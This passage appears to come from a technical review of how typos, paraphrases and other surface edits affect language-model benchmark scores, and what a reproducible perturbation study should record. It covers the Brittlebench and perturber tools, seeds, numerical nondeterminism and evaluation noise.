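The agreement figures suggest that the human annotators were stricter than GPT-5, the judge. The annotators agreed with each other on 89.2% of pairs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.714 and a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.833, which both correct for chance agreement. If each annotator had rejected only 0.2% of the pairs, any two would have agreed on at least 99.6%. The annotators and GPT-5 agreed on 94.0%. Since GPT-5 rejected almost nothing, most of the remaining 6% were probably pairs that the annotators rejected and GPT-5 accepted. The paper doesn't report how many pairs the annotators rejected.

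If typos damaged 6% of the questions so badly that Claude had to guess among four options, its average accuracy would fall by roughly three points. The measured loss under typos was 4.28 points, so damaged questions could account for much of it. Publishing the annotators' own rejection rate, and the models' scores on the questions they accepted, would remove the doubt.

Annotators who see the altered text beside the original also have an advantage over the model, because they can use the original to decipher it. This advantage could be large when half the words contain typos. Asking new readers to answer the altered questions without seeing the originals would test whether the altered questions are still answerable.

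Romanou and colleagues left runs of spaces out of the validation because they counted them as a formatting change, although these runs harmed Claude's performance most. At the default setting, a 100-character question would receive around ten runs, some in the middle of words. Most questions probably remain readable, but it would be better to check these edits too. Across all the edits except paraphrases, the cosine similarity between original and altered questions averaged 0.962. This is weak additional evidence that the edits preserved meaning, because such scores fell little when Chiang and Lee inserted antonyms.

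Annotators checked the paraphrases separately, and about 98% of their ratings were 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. This supports the finding that good paraphrases do little harm to most models' performance. However, GPT-4o wrote all the paraphrases, and a language model may make a question easier by putting it into more standard wording. Paraphrases written by people might reduce performance more.

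### Results on newer models and other sets of edits

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, tested GPT-5.4, which is newer than either of Brittlebench's commercial models. They made one typo in each of 10% of the words, either replacing a character with one from a neighbouring key or swapping two adjacent letters. They used 100 questions each from GSM8K and three tests of reading and common sense (BoolQ, PIQA and HellaSwag).

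| GPT-5.4 setting | Original questions | Neighbouring keys | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| High reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |

GPT-5.4's loss of 9.3 points without reasoning is almost the same as GPT-5's typo loss in Brittlebench, even though GPT-5.4 was tested with much sparser typos. The tasks also differ, so this doesn't show that GPT-5.4 is more fragile than GPT-5, but newer models can still be vulnerable to typos.

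Zhu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that built-in reasoning increases the damage, whereas chain of thought slightly reduced it for Claude. With 400 questions in total, the 5.4-point difference between GPT-5.4's two losses from neighbouring-key typos is near the limit of what chance could produce. The Claude experiment was far larger, so it is better evidence on whether reasoning helps, but it used a different model and a different way of eliciting reasoning.

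Some of the altered questions in this study probably have a different correct answer, because the typos can hit numerals and, as the paper notes, a corrupted numeral is still a valid numeral. For example, swapping the digits of 48 gives 84, and a model that solves the new problem correctly gets no credit. In an analysis of four open models on GSM8K, 77% of initially correct answers became wrong when a typo hit a numeral, compared with 33% when it did not. Brittlebench prevents its typos from changing equations or mathematical expressions. Any generator for arithmetic questions needs a similar rule that also covers plain numbers.

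In the same study, the effect of typos depended heavily on their position. The researchers took mathematical problems with an added irrelevant sentence and swapped letters either in the part needed for the solution or in an irrelevant passage of equal length. Accuracy fell by 21.0 points when the typos were in the needed part and by 2.5 points when they were in the irrelevant passage. Two generators that alter the same share of words can therefore cause very different drops in accuracy if one of them leaves the important words unchanged. Inserting fillers such as "um" or "you know" had little effect, so a longer prompt alone does not explain the drop.

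*How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) asked models to predict a program's output after changing either the program or its input. GPT-5.2 did substantially worse on the altered items. Rewriting a program without changing what it does tests invariance. Changing the input usually changes the correct output, so that part of the experiment is closer to HELM's equivariance tests, and a lower score there may only mean that some of the new problems are harder.

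In studies of other languages and tasks, typos tend to do more harm than most other surface edits, but the size of the loss varies widely. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), heavy keyboard typos in French questions lowered the accuracy of six models by between 0.89 and 4.02 points. Gemma 3 27B lost less accuracy under heavy typos than under light ones, although its predicted probabilities got worse. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested whether 41 models could identify what a user wants from a short request. Typos lowered accuracy most, swapping adjacent words lowered it by 2.2 points on average, and putting everything in lower case caused no measurable loss. Qwen2-7B had the highest accuracy on the original requests but lost nearly nine times as much to typos as Qwen2.5-7B.

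The older, small models in *LANTERN* (2026) mostly lost up to about 10%, though some gained slightly on individual benchmarks. Neither Brittlebench nor the GPT-5.4 experiment measures how much the strongest models of autumn 2026 lose under the same edits.

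## Making a perturbation and its score repeatable, 2022 onward

These typo results vary partly because "typo" covers quite different edits. Brittlebench's typos alter about half the words of a question, compared with 10% in the GPT-5.4 experiment. IBM's perturber alone has three versions. `typos` introduces character errors, `realistic_typos` imitates slips such as transposed letters and missed spaces, and `typo_paraphrase` has a language model rewrite the text with natural-looking mistakes.

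In Tran's test on 1,172 science questions, `realistic_typos` lowered mean accuracy by 2.30 percentage points. Typos in Brittlebench lowered the eight models' scores by between 4.28 and 9.32 points each. The models, questions and scoring differ too, so nobody can tell from these figures how much of the gap comes from the typos themselves.

Tran published perturber in October 2026 to remove this source of doubt. Two studies that use the same edit, settings and version of the program should give their models the same text.

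### One edit per call

perturber changes text and does nothing else. It runs no target model and computes no score. Its single function takes a text, the name of an edit, the edit's parameters and a seed, which is a number that fixes the program's random choices. Users can call the function from Python, from the command line or over a network.

The catalogue sorts its 68 edits into 11 families. The edits include misspellings, padding, paraphrases, switches between equivalent conventions such as British and American spelling, and reorderings of a JSON schema, which describes the format a program's data must follow. One entry returns the text unchanged, as a control. Eight others carry a warning label, mostly because they inject hidden instructions or otherwise change the task, so a robustness benchmark should leave them out.

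To combine edits, the user passes the output of one call to the next, and the order can change the result. Applying title case to "hello world" gives "Hello World", and merging the words then gives "HelloWorld". Merging first gives "helloworld", which title case turns into "Helloworld". The order can also affect how much of a benchmark question remains. If a typo turns "the" into "teh", a later edit that deletes stop words will probably leave it in.

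Before every call, perturber resets its random number generators to the seed, which is 0 unless the user picks another. Tran ran each of 63 deterministic edits 20 times across five seeds, and the output never varied for a given seed. He also compared the library with the network service, apparently by running all 63 edits on six inputs, and found identical output in all 378 comparisons. Both run the same code, so a match was likely. The test rules out damage in transit, such as a garbled accent, but doesn't compare different computers or versions of the package.

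The guarantee excludes 16 edits that a language model writes, because the same request can produce different wording each time. The 63 and the 16 add up to 79, which is 11 more than the catalogue's 68. The extra 11 are probably ten edits that perturber can run through Brittlebench's own code and one persona edit that the public release omits for licensing reasons.

If a designer resets the random number generator to the same seed before each item, an edit that draws one number per word will use the same numbers every time. For example, the second word of every question might get a typo while the third word never does. The designer can avoid this by calculating each item's seed from its identifier with a published rule, which is just as repeatable.

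### A repeatable edit can still change the meaning

Tran asked Llama 3.3 70B whether the original and altered texts in each of 313 pairs had the same meaning. A yes would be correct for two nearly identical texts, so he also measured each pair's edit distance, the amount of character-level change.

The judge accepted every formatting, normalisation and padding edit, but only 74% of the word-level ones. On average, it accepted 67% of the edits that belong in a robustness test and 15% of those with the warning label, so it could tell some harmful edits from harmless ones. Tran calls edit distance "nearly orthogonal" to the judge's verdicts, but the rank correlation was −0.37, so larger edits tended to fail more often.

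The corpus has only six inputs, which Tran chose by hand. If each of the catalogue's 15 word-level edits was applied once to each input, the 74% comes from about 90 pairs. The judge rated every pair three times, but the repeats add little information because it ran at temperature zero, where a model always picks its most likely next token. At least one of its verdicts also looks wrong, since it accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France". Tran describes the corpus as a check that the method works and warns against using it to rank individual edits.

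Romanou and colleagues asked a judge whether the edits in Brittlebench preserved the correct answer, not the meaning, and reported a preservation rate of 99.8%. The samples also differ. Brittlebench's 2,400 pairs apply four edits to real benchmark questions, while perturber's six inputs include a sentence about a quick brown fox, which has no correct answer to preserve. Neither rate can therefore be used to check the other. A benchmark designer needs to know whether edits preserve the correct answers to the benchmark's own items.

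### What still varies when the edit is fixed

A seed is useful only alongside the version of the software that uses it. Brittlebench's settings table lists the AugLy functions for typos, splits and merges and their probabilities, but not the AugLy version or seed. A later AugLy release could draw random numbers in a different order and misspell different words at the same settings. TextAttack's recipes have changed between releases in similar ways.

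Model-written paraphrases are even harder to recreate. Romanou and colleagues used GPT-4o to write theirs, and OpenAI can change or withdraw the model behind that name. Publishing the paraphrases is the only dependable solution.

The same applies to a target model accessed through a company's interface. Brittlebench identifies GPT-5 by its dated version, `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, so a later researcher knows which model to request, but the provider may retire that version or change the software that runs it.

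The target model also receives more than the question. A chat template adds markers that separate the user's message from the system instruction, and a benchmark program may add solved examples and a cue to answer. Five quotation marks "at the start of the prompt" could therefore come before all of this text or only before the question, which would give the model different inputs. Saving the complete input for a few items shows where the marks were placed.

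Answer extraction can introduce errors. The system instruction in one Brittlebench procedure requires the model to put its choice in an answer tag and, as printed, lists only the letters A to D. MathQA questions have five options, so a model that follows the instruction exactly cannot choose the fifth.

A score can also change with how unreadable answers are handled and how results are averaged. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on unaltered questions is 78.64% in Brittlebench's main results and 92.00% in its test of reasoning, even without chain of thought. The main figure weights the six benchmarks equally. The second figure apparently pools all the questions, which gives larger benchmarks more weight, and it excludes questions for which the program could not extract both answers. Comparing a baseline from one analysis with an altered score from the other would therefore give a meaningless difference.

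### How rounding changes an answer

A language model writes a response one token at a time. In greedy decoding, it always takes the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should produce the same response. It often doesn't, because computers round the numbers they add up.

Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Between 16 and 32, it can represent only multiples of 0.125. Suppose the scores of two possible next words are 20.07 for "Since" and 20.05 for "First". BF16 rounds them to 20.125 and 20.000, and the model writes "Since". Changing the type of graphics processor (GPU) or the batch size (the number of prompts processed together) may change the order in which the same numbers are added, which slightly changes the rounding errors. If the scores come out as 20.06 and 20.07, they round to 20.000 and 20.125, and the model writes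 "First". The model then generates the rest of its output from a different text, and its final answer may change.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested greedy decoding under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. For one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model running in BF16, accuracy on the AIME'24 mathematics test had a standard deviation of up to 9 percentage points, or nearly three of the test's 30 problems. In FP32, a 32-bit format with about seven significant digits, the variation almost disappeared.

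Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) found in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* that outputs can also differ between BF16 and another 16-bit format, FP16, on the same hardware. Their partial remedy recalculates the model's last step in FP32 whenever the leading scores are close. This raised the share of identical outputs by 22 to 36 percentage points on one type of GPU and by 12 to 21 on two others, while slowing the model by about 4%. The benefit disappeared when the model processed eight or more prompts at once, because most of the error then came from earlier steps.

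Rounding matters for Brittlebench because its brittleness score counts differences between runs as prompt sensitivity. When a program compares the probabilities of four options, a rounding error can change the answer only if the two most probable options are almost tied. But the procedure with the answer tag lets open models write up to 32,768 tokens, and a rounding error can change the rest of the response wherever two candidate tokens are almost tied.

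A greedy search attack can go wrong in the same way. Suppose two substitutes for a word lower the correct label's score to 0.6119 and 0.6121. TextFooler keeps the first. On another GPU the order of the two scores may reverse, so the attack keeps the other substitute and tests its next edits in a different sentence. One run may then succeed where the other fails. Fixing the seed doesn't prevent this, because the attack makes no random choices. Only the saved perturbations show what each model received.

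### Measuring the noise between runs

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, divides the uncertainty of a benchmark score into two parts. Prediction noise is the variation between a model's answers to the same question. Data noise comes from having one particular set of questions instead of another equally good set. For N questions with K answers each, the standard error (SE) of the average score follows from

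SE² = (V_data + V_prediction / K) / N,

where V_data and V_prediction are the variances of the two parts. More answers per question reduce only the prediction noise.

The formula also applies to the difference between two scores on the same questions. Suppose a model answers 1,000 original questions and their altered versions, and for the difference between its two scores V_data is 0.02 and V_prediction is 0.08. With one answer to each version, the standard error is 1.0 percentage point. Four answers to each version reduce it to 0.63, and further answers cannot reduce it below 0.45.

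Wang measured both parts on more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that prediction noise was typically larger. The table shows the consequences for HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, when two models each solve about half of them. "Paired" means the analysis compares the models problem by problem instead of comparing only their averages.

| Analysis | Smallest difference that counts as significant |
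|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many answers | 2–4 points |

A test of fixed perturbations suits the paired analysis because every altered item has its own original. The comparison also involves one model instead of two, and Wang expects larger gains when the compared systems are similar. But researchers have to keep the result for each item, because the paired analysis can't be done from two average scores.

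If an edit turns b correct answers wrong and c wrong answers right among n items, the standard error of the change in accuracy is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

With perturber's `confusable_words` edit, about 30 of 1,172 answers change from right to wrong and about 20 change from wrong to right. The standard error is 0.60 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about ±1.2. The reported loss of 0.85 points is therefore too small to distinguish from zero on any one model, though the same loss across several models would be better evidence.

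Researchers can run the unaltered questions twice to find out how many changed answers come from the edit. If 50 of 1,000 answers change after an edit, but 40 also change when they rerun the originals, the edit explains few of the changes. The control entry in perturber makes this comparison easy to include.

Fixing the model's random seed is a poor substitute for repeated runs. Wang calls it brittle because it works only on exactly the same model. Lowering the temperature has the same weakness and can also change the average score, so the result would no longer reflect the model's performance at its usual temperature.

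### How Brittlebench's headline changed from 12% to 21%

Tran cites the second version of Brittlebench, apparently the one dated 7 April 2026, for an accuracy loss of up to 12%. The conclusion of the October version gives a loss of about 21%. The two versions differ in how they score the open models and summarise the results. All figures in the table are for prompts without solved examples, and the losses are in percentage points.

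| | April version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| How open models answer | Program compares option probabilities | Model writes a response with an answer tag |
| Loss reported for a group of edits | Average | Worst edit |
| Llama 3.1 8B: original accuracy | 46.94% | 43.48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B: loss from padding | 2.41 | 21.61 |
| Qwen3-32B: original accuracy | 54.76% | 81.53% |
| Qwen3-32B: loss from padding | 6.44 | 5.41 |
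| Claude Opus 4.5: original accuracy | 78.64% | 78.64% |
| Claude Opus 4.5: loss from word-level edits | 3.23 | 6.49 |

Claude's reported loss doubled between the April and October versions only because the table now shows the loss from the worst edit. Its underlying results did not change. The six word-level losses in the October version average 3.22, the same as in April apart from rounding.

The new scoring increased Llama 3.1 8B's average padding loss, and reporting only the worst kind of padding accounted for the rest of the increase in the reported loss.

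The headline figures also cover different kinds of prompts. The 12% probably comes from the 12.83% padding loss that the April version reports for prompts with solved examples, while the 21% is for prompts without them. The October version's largest padding loss with solved examples is 27.34 points, so the like-for-like increase is greater than the difference between the headline figures.

The new scoring also reordered the models on unaltered questions. In April, Llama 3.3 70B had the highest average of the six open models, followed by Llama 3.1 70B. In October, all three Qwen models were ahead of all three Llamas. Spearman's rank correlation between the two orders is 0.14. The most disruptive edit in Brittlebench left an average correlation of 0.63 between the original and altered rankings, so the new scoring apparently changed the ranking more than any of the edits did.

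The often quoted finding that a single edit changes the ranking in 63% of cases is probably still based on the April scores. The rank correlations in the October version match those in the April version, which would be very unlikely if Romanou and colleagues had recalculated them with the new scores. Anyone who cites a Brittlebench figure should therefore name the version and the scoring method.

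### What a reproducible study should record

Each record in the table would have prevented or exposed a problem described above.

| Record | Problem without it |
|---|---|
| Every original and altered text, with an item identifier | GPT-4o may not write the same paraphrases again, and a near-tie can lead an attack to a different text |
| Each edit's name, parameters, seed rule and software version | "Typos" can affect half the words or a tenth of them |
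| The order of combined edits | "hello world" becomes "HelloWorld" or "Helloworld" |
| The exact question put to the judges, and the items they checked | Preservation rates of 74% and 99.8% look contradictory |
| The target model's dated version or its exact weights | A company can change the model behind a name |
| The complete input for sample items, including the chat template | "The start of the prompt" can mean several places |
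| The answer-extraction rule, and the number of unreadable answers to original and altered items | Llama 3.1 8B's average loss from padding rose from 2.4 to 9.5 points under new scoring |
| Number format, GPU type and count, batch size and inference software | Accuracy on AIME'24 varied by up to 9 points under greedy decoding |
| At least two runs on the unaltered items | Ordinary variation between runs looks like an effect of the edit |
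| The result for every item, including changes in both directions | A net loss of ten answers hides fifty changes |
| The averaging method, and whether a loss is a mean or a maximum | Claude's reported loss doubled although its results stayed the same |
| For an attack, the full printout of its settings and its query budget | A recipe's name does not reveal a changed threshold or an early stop |
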